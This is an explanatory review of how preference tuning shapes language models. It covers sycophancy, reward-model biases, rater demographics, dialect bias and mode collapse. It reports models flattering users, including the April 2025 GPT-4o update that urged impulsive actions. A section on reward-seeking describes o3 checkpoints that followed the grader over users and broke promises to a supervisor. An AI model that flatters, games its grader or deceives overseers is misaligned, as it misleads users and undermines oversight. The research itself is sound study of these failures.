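| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid, about facts | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Contested, about morals or relationships | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Invalid, about morals or relationships | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

The overall preference for agreement is weak, and in HH-RLHF much of it comes from cases where agreement is right. This weakens the simple explanation that models learn to flatter because people like flattery. Chatbot Arena is the exception, since its voters favoured agreement most strongly on invalid claims about morals or relationships. The difference has several possible causes, because the datasets had different judges and gave them different things to judge. Bhattacharjee and colleagues add that rewarding agreement with valid claims can still do harm in training, because a reward model may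 learn from it to reward agreement in general.

Newer models still show sycophancy. *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses* (2026) compared how seven models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, judged the writers of posts in independent evaluations and in replies to those writers as users. In the replies, the models softened or withheld criticism and moved towards agreement. The comparison doesn't show which part of their training is responsible.

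### A confident tone

Raters can see an answer's length and lists, but a confident tone is more troublesome because it makes errors harder to notice. Hosking and colleagues instructed several models to answer either cautiously or authoritatively. Crowdworkers looked for errors in the answers without seeing the instruction, and the three researchers then carefully checked a sample themselves. The table leaves out refusals, which became much more common under the cautious instruction.

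| Instruction to the model | Answers with factual errors, according to crowdworkers | According to the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Be cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Be authoritative | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The crowdworkers got the order backwards, finding the fewest errors in the authoritative answers, which contained the most. Even if all their marks were correct, they caught about one in eleven of the errors in those answers, compared with more than half in the cautious ones. Their instructions had told them to check facts on Wikipedia or Google. The exact rates are uncertain because the researchers knew what they were testing and checked only a subset, but the gap is too large for that to matter much.

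In a study by Hosking and colleagues, answers that people rated as more assertive also got higher quality scores, with a correlation of 0.68. This could mean that assertiveness impresses people or that good answers sound assertive. It is less clear whether preference tuning makes models more assertive. Llama 2 13B, which Meta trained with RLHF, was more assertive at a given level of quality than the other models in the study, but those models also differed in base model and training data. The researchers call this evidence preliminary.

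### Which biases come from people?

A habit in the finished model may come from the raters or from the reward model trained to predict their preferences. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, separated the two by giving people and reward models the same pairs of answers. They studied length, list structure, jargon, flattery and vagueness, with 100 questions for each.

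For each question, GPT-4o rewrote an answer to add more of one feature, such as jargon. In an answer about exercise, keeping blood pressure healthy might become "hemodynamic homeostasis". Rewriting can also change other things, such as polish, so comparing the new version with the original would have been unfair. GPT-4o therefore rewrote the new version again into a plain answer. Three people compared each pair of rewrites, and the majority decided. Four open reward models, all trained on the same large collection of comparisons, scored the same pairs.

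Averaged over the five features, the reward models tended to choose the answer with more of the feature (correlation +0.36), while people slightly tended to choose the one with less (−0.12). Overall, the reward models disagreed with the human majority on 39.4% of pairs, compared with the 50% expected from random guessing.

How often reward models disagreed with people varied widely by feature. Reward models chose the version with a list 89.5% of the time, but people mostly did the same, and the two disagreed on only about 15% of pairs, so people really do prefer lists. On jargon and vagueness, reward models disagreed with people more than half the time, so random guessing would have predicted people's choices better. Reward models chose the flattering answer about as often as people did, but frequently on different questions, so the two disagreed on about 40% of pairs.

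The training data partly explains this. In a sample of 2,500 comparisons, answers with list structure beat answers without it 65.5% of the time, and answers with jargon beat answers without it 54.4% of the time. The advantage for jargon is small and may not mean that raters like jargon, since experts use technical terms and also tend to give better answers. A reward model has no direct way to distinguish a preference for jargon from a preference for better answers.

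Some of the apparent magnification is simple arithmetic. Suppose that raters choose the more technical of two otherwise equal answers 54.4% of the time, and that a reward model learns this perfectly. By the Bradley-Terry formula, the technical answer then gets a score higher by

ln(0.544/0.456) ≈ 0.18

This gap is tiny, but the reward model gives the same scores every time, so the technical answer will win 100% of such pairs. Counting wins therefore measures how consistent a bias is, not how large it is. The same caution applies to the 200-pair tests of Zhang and colleagues, but it doesn't fully explain their result. Scoring the same way every time can make a mild preference certain but can't reverse it, and people on average leaned against these features.

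Another complication is that different people judged the test pairs and the training data. Bharadwaj and colleagues also suggest that a feature stands out more when it is the only difference between two answers. Someone who would overlook jargon in an ordinary comparison may object to it when the answers differ in no other way. If so, some of the gap reflects the difference between attentive judgement and the hurried judgement that the reward models learned from.

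The AI judges Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet chose the flattering answer roughly 75% to 85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people. The wording of a judge's rubric can contribute to this. Bhattacharjee and colleagues picked 20 values, such as empathy and social harmony, that seemed likely to make a judge favour agreement. They trained a small Llama model with rubrics that either emphasised or suppressed each value. Emphasising these values raised inappropriate agreement by about three percentage points. Emphasising values picked at random sometimes raised it and sometimes lowered it.

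### When a taste is reasonable

Many of these preferences can make answers more useful. A recipe is easier to follow as numbered steps, and a longer answer about a medicine may contain a warning that a shorter one left out. Singhal and colleagues say that length may be legitimate to optimise for if it brings more information. Preference training is meant to give readers what they want, so it would be odd to treat all of these preferences as errors.

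Controlled comparisons help show whether raters want a feature itself or something that usually comes with it. If people still choose a list over prose with the same content, they want the list, and a reward model that favours it is working as intended. If they stop choosing longer answers when the extra length adds no information, they wanted the information. Confidence needs a different test, because people may keep choosing confident answers however carefully the pairs are matched. Someone has to check the facts to find out whether the confident tone hides something raters would object to. For answers that agree with the user, the equivalent check is whether the user was right.

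By these standards, rewarding structure looks mostly legitimate, while rewarding jargon and vagueness looks mostly like a mistake by the reward model. Raters really do prefer confident answers, but this preference misleads them. The case for rewarding length is mixed. Hosking and colleagues found that quality scores rose with length only until answers became repetitive. When Singhal and colleagues balanced the Stack Exchange data for length, the tuned model's answers shrank from 257 tokens to 148, yet AI judges preferred them 57% of the time to answers from a model tuned with the ordinary reward model.

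To remove biases from their reward models, Bharadwaj and colleagues gave them extra training on pairs in which the losing answer had one of the five features added. The models' disagreement with people fell by 22.8 percentage points for vagueness and 17.1 for jargon, but only 3.4 for length. It rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for structure and from 40.6% to 44.4% for flattery, because the models had not favoured these two features more than people did, and the training made the models favour them too little.

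Deleting the formatted examples is no better. When Zhang and colleagues removed every pair with bold text or a list, they lost 57% of their dataset, and the reward model became worse at judging everything else. They had more success training a reward model with two outputs, one meant to track formatting and the other quality. This reduced how often it chose lists from 92.5% to 54%, with little or no loss of accuracy. But a test that averages over many questions can't show whether a list suits a particular one, and people who generally like lists may not want one in a condolence letter.

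### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because the model had become too eager to please. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions.

The update combined several changes, each of which had looked beneficial when tested alone. One was a new reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI considers this signal often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But it believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It thinks user feedback probably amplified the shift because it sometimes favours agreeable answers. *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), which reproduces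 part of the company's first statement, also attributes the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback.

A user who clicks thumbs-up is judging an answer about their own plan, poem or quarrel, so they have more reason to enjoy being told they are right than a contractor, who usually judges answers to other people's questions. A user who clicks on the spot also can't yet know whether the advice will turn out well.

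The checks before release shared this weakness. OpenAI tried the update on a small number of users, who seemed to like it, but the trial counted thumbs-up clicks and users' preferences, so a model that had learned to win approval was likely to pass. The company's standard evaluations also generally looked good, but none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI released the update anyway because of the positive results, a decision it later described as "the wrong call".

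OpenAI finished the release on Friday 25 April. By Sunday it had decided that the model's behaviour was unacceptable and changed the system prompt to limit the damage, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version. It promised to test for sycophancy before future releases and to let concerns about behaviour block a launch even when the metrics look good. Its diagnosis is an early assessment. It published no experiment that removed the user feedback and kept the other changes, so outsiders can't tell how much of the problem the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings caused.

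### Learning what the grader wants

So far, optimisation has strengthened particular habits, such as writing lists. A model might instead learn to work out whatever its grader rewards and supply it. Such a model would be hard to distinguish from one that aims to help its users, because both behave the same way whenever the grader rewards helpful behaviour.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, found a way to test whether a model follows its grader's preferences or its users'. The team, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, took four versions of OpenAI's o3 model from successive stages of one reinforcement-learning run without safety training. They further trained two copies of each version on thousands of invented memos, articles and similar documents. One copy's documents described a grader that rewards double quotation marks in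 code and users who prefer single ones. The other copy's documents reversed these preferences. If the two copies then use different quotation marks, the direction of the difference shows whose preferences the model follows.

Across 14 coding tests, later versions of the model sided more with the grader when documents set it against users, OpenAI's leadership or a made-up European law. When the documents set two of the other parties against each other, the results changed comparatively little between training stages. This suggests that training had increased the influence of the grader in particular.

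A second experiment tested honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, and then faced a coding task that it could complete only by breaking the promise. When the documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task and leaders who want honesty, a late version broke its promise 87% of the time. When the grader rewarded honesty and the leaders wanted the task finished, it did so 9% of the time. An early version broke its promise 40% and 24% of the time, respectively. The late version's honesty depended heavily on whether it had learned that honesty was rewarded. A test in which the model could falsify reports gave a similar pattern.

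The team examined several other explanations, including that later versions had absorbed the documents better, and found none that accounted for the change. If the team is right, correcting a grader's biases one at a time would only partly solve the problem, because the model would adapt to whatever the corrected grader rewarded.

The result comes from a single training run, mostly on short coding tasks. The grader was an automated program that scored code, and no human raters were involved. Højmark and colleagues note that a model may reason about its grader in tasks that resemble its training but still rely on simpler habits of pleasing the user in ordinary chat.

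## Whose judgements the models learn

Human graders reward different answers depending on who they are and the instructions they receive. Ouyang and colleagues wrote that they had aligned InstructGPT to the stated preferences of a specific group, mostly their contractors and themselves, and did not claim to have captured "human values" in general.

### The people behind InstructGPT

The team chose its contractors with a screening test. Candidates flagged text that might upset people, ranked model answers, and wrote replies to delicate prompts. The researchers looked for roughly 75% agreement with their own flags and rankings, and an average score of about 6 out of 7 for the written replies. They could not legally hire by demographic group, so they asked candidates which topics or cultural groups they felt able to judge sensitive speech about. A test like this finds careful raters, but it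 also favours people whose judgements are already close to the researchers' own.

Nineteen contractors answered a voluntary survey about themselves. 22% were Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi and 17% American. About three-quarters were under 35, nobody was 65 or older, and nearly nine in ten had a university degree. Each person accounts for about five percentage points, so the survey gives only a rough picture.

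The contractors agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. A second group of raters, whom the team hired as a check and did not screen, agreed 77.3% of the time, so the screening doesn't seem to have produced the agreement. To save money, the team had only one contractor judge most comparisons, so where two people would have disagreed, the data usually contains one person's choice and no sign that it was contested.

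Ouyang and colleagues, who trained InstructGPT, influenced the results too. They wrote the contractors' instructions and answered questions about difficult cases in a shared chat room. They told contractors to put helpfulness first when labelling training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations. InstructGPT also had an odd habit of hedging. When asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, it replied that there was no way to predict this accurately. The researchers suspect that it hedged partly because they had told contractors to reward "epistemic humility", a willingness to admit uncertainty. If so, different contractors with the same instructions might have produced the same hedging.

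The prompts also came from a narrow group. Most were from OpenAI's customers, whom the company picked from a waitlist that began with its own employees. A customer building a product may want something its users don't, such as answers that keep them on the site longer.

### Asking models to take opinion polls

If raters pass on their opinions as well as their tastes, tuning should bring a model's answers to opinion polls closer to those of people like the raters. Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023), in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, tested nine models from OpenAI and another developer, AI21 Labs, on 1,498 multiple-choice questions from Pew Research polls. For each question they read off the probability that the model gave to each answer letter, and compared the result with the answers of 60 groups of Americans. The score for one question is

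1 − W/(N − 1)

where N is the number of possible answers and W is the Wasserstein distance, the average number of steps by which probability has to move along the answer scale to turn one distribution into the other. Suppose everyone in a group answers "a great deal" on a four-point scale. A model that always answers "a fair amount" is one step away and scores 0.67, while one that always answers "not at all" scores 0. The table shows average scores for a base and a tuned model from each company.

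| Group | OpenAI, base (davinci) | OpenAI, tuned (text-davinci-003) | AI21, base (j1-grande) | AI21, tuned (j1-grande-v2-beta) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very conservative | 0.772 | 0.661 | 0.805 | 0.778 |
| Moderate | 0.792 | 0.705 | 0.810 | 0.804 |
| Liberal | 0.774 | 0.721 | 0.786 | 0.788 |
| Income under $30,000 | 0.801 | 0.692 | 0.825 | 0.813 |
| Income $100,000 or more | 0.777 | 0.708 | 0.794 | 0.790 |

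The answers from OpenAI's base model were closest to those of moderates and people on low incomes. After tuning, they were closest to those of liberals and people on high incomes. AI21's model changed much less, perhaps because j1-grande had already had some tuning. The company's descriptions are too incomplete to rule this out.

The tuned model's score is lower than the base model's for every group in the table, including liberals. Tuning therefore moved OpenAI's model further from every group, not towards liberals as people often say, though the gap is smallest for liberals. One reason is that text-davinci-003 typically gave over 99% of its probability to a single answer, and hardly any group of people is that unanimous. For example, it expressed approval of Joe Biden more than 99% of the time, which makes it less like real Democrats than a model that sometimes gave a different answer would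 be.

The groups closest to OpenAI's tuned models resemble the contractors in the InstructGPT survey, who were mostly well educated. Santurkar and colleagues note the resemblance but warn against drawing strong conclusions from it, because OpenAI had not published who rated its commercial models. The leaning also varied by topic. On religion, text-davinci-003 and its predecessor came closer to conservatives. Telling a model to answer as a member of a group usually brought its answers slightly closer to that group's, but the model still matched some groups better than others.

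### Are the models answering the question?

A model that picks answers by their letter, or at random, can also appear to have political opinions. In *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models* (2023), Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner asked 43 models 25 questions from a US Census Bureau survey about personal facts such as sex, income and health insurance. When they shuffled the answers, every model tended to favour whichever was labelled A, and this tendency was strongest in models with a few billion parameters or fewer.

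The team then averaged each model's answers over the different orders, which cancels any preference for a letter or position. The base models' averaged answers were split almost evenly among the options. They split about as evenly on whether the person had given birth in the past year, to which most people say no, as on whether the person was male or female. Tuned models' answers varied more from question to question. But even GPT-4, which came closest to the census figures, was closer to them than to random choice on only 6 of the 25 questions.

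This matters for the poll scores because random answers match some groups better than others. Suppose 55% of one group and 90% of another answer yes to a yes-or-no question. A model that picks yes or no with equal probability scores 0.95 for the first group and 0.60 for the second, so it seems to represent the first group even though its answers don't depend on either group's opinions. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found the same pattern in the Pew polls. Moderates, people on low incomes, Protestants and Catholics had the most evenly spread answers in their categories, and these were the groups that base models had seemed to represent. Widowed people and those over 65, whom all the models matched poorly, had the least evenly spread answers.

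This explanation is convincing for base models but less so for text-davinci-003. A model that gives one answer a 99% probability isn't answering at random, and random answers would have come closest to those of moderates. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues suggest that the shift towards liberals could instead come from preferences for certain letters or positions, but Santurkar and colleagues had tried other answer orders and reported that their results held. The shift may well be real, but polls of this kind are weak evidence for it. A model's multiple-choice answers may also differ from what it would write in conversation, and text-davinci-003 is now a very old model.

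### Ratings from people in many countries

Collecting ratings from people avoids the problem of asking models to behave like them. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) collected 8,011 conversations between 21 models and 1,500 participants born in 75 countries. Each participant wrote an opening message, received up to four answers from different models, and rated each answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The team asked the models to stay under 50 words so that length would affect the ratings less. It also asked participants to have most of their conversations about their values or a controversial topic, where people were likely to disagree.

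The ranking of models depended on who was rating. Compared with the overall ranking, Google's PaLM 2 was four places lower among participants in the United States, and the small open model Mistral 7B was seven places higher among those in Africa. Some of this is noise, since random samples of 100 participants also produced quite different rankings. People in different places may also ask about different things, so a model can lose places because of a topic it handles badly. Kirk and colleagues therefore looked at clusters of nearly identical prompts, such as one in which seven religious and seven non-religious participants asked whether God exists. People who had asked the same thing still disagreed about the answers.

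The team also simulated what happens when a few people choose a model for everyone. It repeatedly drew groups from its US participants, let each group pick the model with the highest average rating, and measured how well that choice suited others. Groups of ten picked a poor model more often than groups of 100, and all-male groups tended to pick models that suited everyone else less well. Groups of 100 white participants picked models that suited the population as a whole better than the choices of representative groups did, but suited non-white participants worse. White participants are the majority, so their gains can outweigh other people's losses in the average.

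No choice would have pleased everyone. A participant who saw the most popular model alongside three random others had only a 45% chance of rating it highest, compared with the 25% expected by chance. Ouyang and colleagues had already written that nobody can train one system to match everyone's preferences at once. They suggested models that different groups could adjust to their own preferences, though these might still affect people outside the group.

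### Dialect

A reward model can also serve people badly by misjudging answers in their kind of English. In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) studied African American Language, a variety with its own grammar and pronunciation that many Black people in the United States and Canada speak. They took 1,843 prompts in mainstream English, each with a better and a worse answer, and used rules to convert the prompts and answers into African American Language. The rules change grammar, for instance by dropping "is", and respell some words to reflect pronunciation.

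All 17 reward models in the study became worse at picking the better answer when the prompts and answers changed dialect. Accuracy fell by about four percentage points on average, and the drop was statistically significant for 12 of the models. For the prompt "What is my partner's iPhone PIN?", one reward model correctly scored a refusal above an answer that gave the PIN as "1234". When the prompt became "What my partner iPhone PIN?" and the answers changed dialect too, the same model scored the "1234" answer higher.

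The models also gave mainstream versions of the answers higher scores than versions converted into African American Language, often by a wide margin. But this may partly reflect awkward conversion. In earlier work, speakers of African American Language rated the results of the pronunciation rules 4.7 out of 5 for preserving meaning but only 3 out of 5 for naturalness. On 2,365 pairs of texts written or translated by people, nine reward models scored the African American Language version significantly higher, six scored the mainstream version higher, and two showed no clear difference. This test is also imperfect, because the texts were mostly tweets with no prompt, which reward models don't normally score. Even so, it leaves some doubt about whether the models generally score the dialect lower.

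When the prompt was in African American Language, all 17 models preferred a reply in mainstream English. It is not clear that this preference is wrong. Mire and colleagues cite a study in which speakers of African American Language rated a chatbot that used it as less trustworthy, and less suited to its role, than one that used standard English. A reward model that misses a privacy violation because of how the user writes is much harder to defend.

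The raters may not be the main cause of reward models' lower accuracy on African American Language. Mire and colleagues found little of the dialect in the public comparison datasets, which may partly explain the lower accuracy. Reward models also start out as pretrained language models, so some of the weakness may exist before any training on human choices.

### Why models "delve"

Raters' own English is a popular explanation for another quirk, ChatGPT's overuse of "delve". In biomedical abstracts, "delves" rose from 0.21 uses per million words in 2020 to 14.38 in 2024, presumably because researchers were writing with ChatGPT. Some commentators guessed that the word is common in the English of raters in countries such as Nigeria. Juzek and Ward (2024), in *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?*, looked for "delve" and similar words in samples of English from around the world and found no variety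 that used them especially often. But most of the samples contained only about a million words, which is not much for finding rare words.

Juzek and Ward also asked 201 people in India to choose between abstracts with and without such words. The overall result was inconclusive, but people tended to reject abstracts with "delve" in the first sentence. Some of them may have recognised the word as a sign of AI writing by then.

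Juzek and Ward (2025) made the second, larger attempt in *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*. They first had the base and instruct versions of a small Llama 3.2 model continue 9,853 abstracts. The verb "underscore" appeared 4.3 times per million words in the base model's text and 124.9 times in the instruct model's. The rates for "nuanced" were 0.6 and 51.4, but 0.6 per million is only one or two uses in the whole sample, so the exact ratio is meaningless. The instruct model used 814 words significantly more often than the base model did, and it used 813 of those more often than the human authors had.

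They then built 30 pairs of abstracts with the same topic and nearly the same length, one with many of these words and one with few. They recruited 400 people from the Global South, where companies often hire raters, and 90% were from Africa. After the researchers removed careless participants, about half of the possible ratings remained. Participants chose the abstract with more of these words 52.4% of the time.

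This is decent evidence that raters slightly prefer the kind of vocabulary that tuned models overuse, although something else about the wording could have influenced them. Whether such a mild preference can explain such large increases depends on how much optimisation magnifies it. The experiment provides little evidence about "delve", because Juzek and Ward excluded it and 20 other notorious words. When the wordier version in a pair contained "nuanced", people chose that version only 46.6% of the time, so they may already have tired of that word too.

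The experiment also can't show that African raters like these words more than American ones would, because no Americans took part. Juzek and Ward leave open whether the cause is age, region, dialect or the task itself. A rater skimming an unfamiliar abstract may take "underscore" as a sign of good writing. Haste is plausible because 158 of the 400 participants failed the attention checks, even though pay averaged $15 an hour. If haste is the cause, hiring raters elsewhere would change little, and giving them more time might help.

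### Replacing the rater with written principles

In constitutional AI, a method developed at Anthropic, a model compares answers against a list of written principles, and its choices replace some of the human comparisons in training. An AI judge doesn't get tired or skim, and people can read and criticise its principles. But much of the raters' influence passes to whoever writes them. InstructGPT's researchers already had some of this influence through the instructions they gave raters, but about 40 contractors each interpreted those instructions a little differently. A single AI judge applies much the same interpretation to every answer, so other people's views no longer dilute a mistake in that interpretation.

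The judge is usually a tuned model itself, so its interpretation may pass on the preferences of the people who rated its own answers. It may also have biases that people don't share, such as GPT-4's bias towards emojis.

Principles can also hide disagreement, because people accept general statements more easily than they agree about particular answers. Kirk and colleagues asked participants to rate the importance of various qualities from 0 to 100. Factuality, fluency and helpfulness averaged between 86 and 89, and their ratings varied fairly little. Reflecting the participant's own values averaged 54, with ratings spread widely on both sides. Participants also wrote their own instructions for an AI, and often mentioned factuality, professionalism, humanness and harmlessness. Two people could agree on that list and still want different answers to a question about abortion.

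The qualities that participants called important in the survey also correlated only weakly with the reasons they later gave for choosing an answer. Kirk and colleagues note that the task's design may have contributed to this. But if the gap is real, training a model on people's stated principles could produce noticeably different results from training it on the same people's ratings. The researchers suggest using ratings like theirs to calibrate AI judges to a wider range of people, which would bring back human raters as a check on the judges.

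### Web text is not neutral either

Raters can skew a model in many ways, but the base model is already biased, because pretraining matches the frequencies in a corpus and people contribute to the web very unequally. Someone who posts every day counts for about 180 times as much as someone who posts twice a year, and someone who never writes online counts only through what others write about them. Kirk and colleagues add that the people whose writing ends up in pretraining data never chose to take part, and that unequal representation can lead models to stereotype minorities.

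The poll studies can't show which groups a base model favours, because its answers were close to random. Other tests show that base models have biases. InstructGPT did no better than GPT-3 on two tests of social bias, which suggests that much of the bias was present before any contractor rated an answer. Mire and colleagues also cite research in which tuning hid racial biases from pretraining without removing them.

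A difference between a base model and its tuned version shows that tuning changed the model, but not which version is closer to the public's views. Finding that out requires a separate measurement of what people think or want. Developers can choose their raters more easily than they can choose who writes on the web. Kirk and colleagues recruited samples in the United States and Britain to match census figures for age, sex and ethnicity, while a developer who wants a more balanced corpus can mostly only filter or reweight existing text.

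## How training turns a mild preference into a narrow range of answers

Juzek and Ward's participants chose the abstract with more of the overused words only 52.4% of the time, yet the instruct model in the same study wrote "underscore" about 29 times as often as its base version. Such a slight preference can have a large effect because preference tuning does not reproduce raters' choices in the proportions in which they made them. It moves probability towards the answers with the highest reward, and only the KL penalty limits how far. The formula for the optimum shows where that limit lies:

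π*(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x,y)/β)

Here π_ref is again the reference model, r is the reward, and β is the weight of the penalty. DPO has the same optimum, so the same arithmetic applies to it.

### How 60:40 becomes 3,300 to 1

Suppose that 60% of raters prefer answer A to answer B, and that the reference model gives the two answers equal probability. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the odds that a rater chooses A are exp(r_A − r_B). Those odds are 60:40, or 1.5, so the two rewards differ by ln 1.5, about 0.41. In the tuned model, the odds of A against B are

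π*(A)/π*(B) = exp((r_A − r_B)/β) = 1.5^(1/β)

With β = 1 the exponent is 1, and the model gives A and B in the ratio 60:40, just as the raters chose them. With β = 0.05 the exponent is 20, and the model gives A about 3,300 times as often as B (1.5^20).

The table gives the share of A among the tuned model's A and B answers, for other preferences and other values of β.

| Raters who prefer A | β = 1 | β = 0.5 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.05 |
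|---|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 51% | 52% | 60% | 69% |
| 55% | 55% | 60% | 88% | 98% |
| 60% | 60% | 69% | 98% | 99.97% |
| 75% | 75% | 90% | 99.998% | over 99.999% |

A β of 0.05 is not an extreme setting. Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, used it to train models to summarise, as Stiennon and colleagues had done before them. (This is a different Kirk from the one who led the PRISM study.)

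The effect of β depends on the scale of the reward, so doubling every reward is equivalent to halving β. The table assumes that a reward gap of 0.41 represents a 60:40 split, which is true if the reward model is well fitted and its output has not been rescaled. It also assumes that the reward model has learned the split correctly, but noisy data can easily hide a slight preference.

The 52.4% preference in Juzek and Ward's experiment corresponds to odds of 1.10 to 1, which a β of 0.05 raises to about 6.8 to 1. Those odds are for whole abstracts that differ in many words, so they aren't comparable with the 29-fold rise of a single verb. But they show that even a preference of two or three percentage points can matter.

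### Preference collapse

In the extreme case, the tuned model practically ignores what a minority of raters prefer. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, call this preference collapse. In their simplest example, which has no KL penalty, 51% of raters prefer one of two answers and the reward model has learned this perfectly. The model that earns the highest average reward then gives the majority's answer every time. This happens even though the reward model has no errors. Earlier work had often blamed such results on the reward model, for example because it had too little data or because one score cannot represent people who disagree.

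Setting β to 1 reproduces the raters' split, as in the first column of the table, only if the reference model gives all the answers equal probability, and no real language model does. Suppose the reference model gives B 99 times as often as A, while 60% of raters prefer A. With β = 1 the odds of A are 1.5/99, or 1 to 66, so the tuned model gives A in only 1.5% of cases. Xiao and colleagues show that replacing KL with other standard measures of divergence does not help, because the reference model's probabilities stay in the formula. Stopping the training early reduces the bias but does not change the distribution the training is moving towards.

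To see how unevenly real reference models divide probability between answers, Xiao and colleagues generated two random answers to each prompt with Llama 2 7B and with OPT-1.3B, a smaller open model. In most pairs, one answer had nearly all of the pair's combined probability, while the reward model predicted a much more even split. The researchers are unsure of the cause but suspect answer length. An answer's probability is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so it shrinks with each token. If every token has a probability of 50%, an answer that is ten tokens longer is about 1,000 times less probable.

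If length is the cause, the measurement overstates the problem for users. Any particular long answer is very improbable, but there are vastly more long answers than short ones, and a user's chance of seeing a certain opinion or joke is the total probability of all the ways of wording it. A model can be 1,000 times as likely to produce one exact text as another that expresses a different opinion, and still express both opinions equally often. To find out whether the range of opinions has narrowed, researchers would have to group the answers by content.

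Whether a model should match its raters' split also depends on the prompt. Xiao and colleagues give the example of a restaurant chain that is choosing between a vegan dish and a spicy meat dish and needs to know whether its customers divide 90:10 or 20:80. On a factual question, matching the split would only reproduce the raters' misconceptions.

### A taste for familiar text

The sharpening described so far requires raters to prefer one answer to the other. For many prompts, such as a request for a joke, dozens of answers are about equally good. The 2025 paper *Verbalized Sampling* argues that these answers usually still get different rewards because raters have a typicality bias, which means they prefer familiar, predictable text when quality is equal. The idea comes from psychology, where experiments have found that people like things more after repeated exposure and more readily believe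 statements that are easy to process.

The paper writes the reward as

r(x,y) = r_true(x,y) + α · log π_ref(y|x)

where r_true is how useful the answer really is, log π_ref measures how typical the text is, and α is the strength of the bias. (The original also has a noise term, which is the same for every answer to a prompt and cancels out.) Putting this reward into the formula for the optimum gives

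π* ∝ π_ref · exp(r_true/β) · exp((α/β) · log π_ref)

The last factor is π_ref raised to the power α/β, so it combines with the first:

π* ∝ π_ref^γ · exp(r_true/β), with γ = 1 + α/β

Whenever α is above zero, γ is above 1. Among equally useful answers, only π_ref^γ varies, and raising probabilities to a power above 1 has the same effect as sampling at a temperature below 1. A γ of 2 corresponds to a temperature of 0.5, but applies to whole answers instead of single tokens.

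Suppose two coffee jokes are equally good, and the reference model tells the first twice as often as the second. With α = 0.57 and β = 0.1, γ is 6.7. Training then raises the ratio from 2:1 to 2^6.7:1, or about 104:1, so the second joke almost never appears, although no rater thinks it is a worse joke. These numbers only illustrate the mechanism, because α depends on how the reward is scaled.

The value of 0.57 comes from a test on HelpSteer, a public dataset in which people rated each answer separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. The researchers formed 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with the same correctness rating, and checked whether the answer rated more helpful was also more probable under a base model. The estimate of α was 0.57 ± 0.07 with Llama 3.1 405B as the base model and 0.65 ± 0.07 with GLM 4.5. If an answer goes from one standard deviation less typical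 than its rival to one standard deviation more typical, its predicted chance of being rated more helpful rises by 17 to 19 percentage points. A wider analysis of 28,283 pairs, which adjusted for correctness instead of requiring a tie, gave slightly lower values of 0.46 and 0.49.

This is good evidence that typical answers get better ratings, but much weaker evidence of how far the bias narrows a model. The test used the average log-probability per token, while the formula for γ uses the log-probability of the whole answer. For a 100-token answer, the total is 100 times the average, so an α of 0.57 per token corresponds to 0.0057 in the formula. With β = 0.1, γ is then 1.06 instead of 6.7, and the 2:1 ratio barely changes. For a three-token answer, such as a name, γ would be 2.9 and the ratio would become about 7:1. If this conversion is right, typicality bias should matter most for very short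 answers, or where β is far below 0.1. However, HelpSteer's answers are not one-word names, so applying its α to very short answers is an extrapolation.

Typicality is also hard to separate from quality. Two answers with the same correctness rating can still differ in clarity or completeness, and a base model gives low probability to muddled text as well as to original text. The estimate of α therefore probably includes some effect of quality. The same doubt applies to a second test in the paper, in which five base models gave the preferred answer a higher probability than the rejected one in 51.6% to 61.7% of pairs, depending on the model and dataset. GPT-4 made the choices in one of the four datasets, so not all of these preferences were human.

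Typicality bias makes common answers more common, so it cannot explain every change that tuning makes to a model's style. The word "underscore", for example, was rare in the base model's text but became 29 times as frequent after tuning. Raters, or the reward model trained on their choices, must have favoured something about such wording that outweighed its rarity. Supervised fine-tuning may also have contributed, since it can make a word typical before preference tuning starts.

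### A narrow target

Some of the narrowing might be a failure of training that better data or more computing power would fix. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, argue that it often is not. They asked what a model would look like if training reached the optimum exactly, and found that with common settings the optimum is itself concentrated on few answers. For any two answers,

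log(π*(y₁)/π*(y₂)) = log(π_ref(y₁)/π_ref(y₂)) + (r(y₁) − r(y₂))/β

If the reference model gives both answers equal probability, their relative probability after training depends only on the reward term. GX-Chen and colleagues describe 0.001 as a commonly used value of β. At that value, a reward gap of 0.1 makes the better answer e^100, or about 2.7 × 10^43, times as probable as the other.

If the rewards are equal, the last term is zero whatever the value of β, so an answer that the reference model gives 15 times as often as another equally good one stays 15 times as frequent in the optimum. Such ties are normal when an automatic check gives 1 to every correct answer and 0 to every wrong one. Lowering β to encourage exploration therefore does not make a rare correct answer more frequent relative to a common one.

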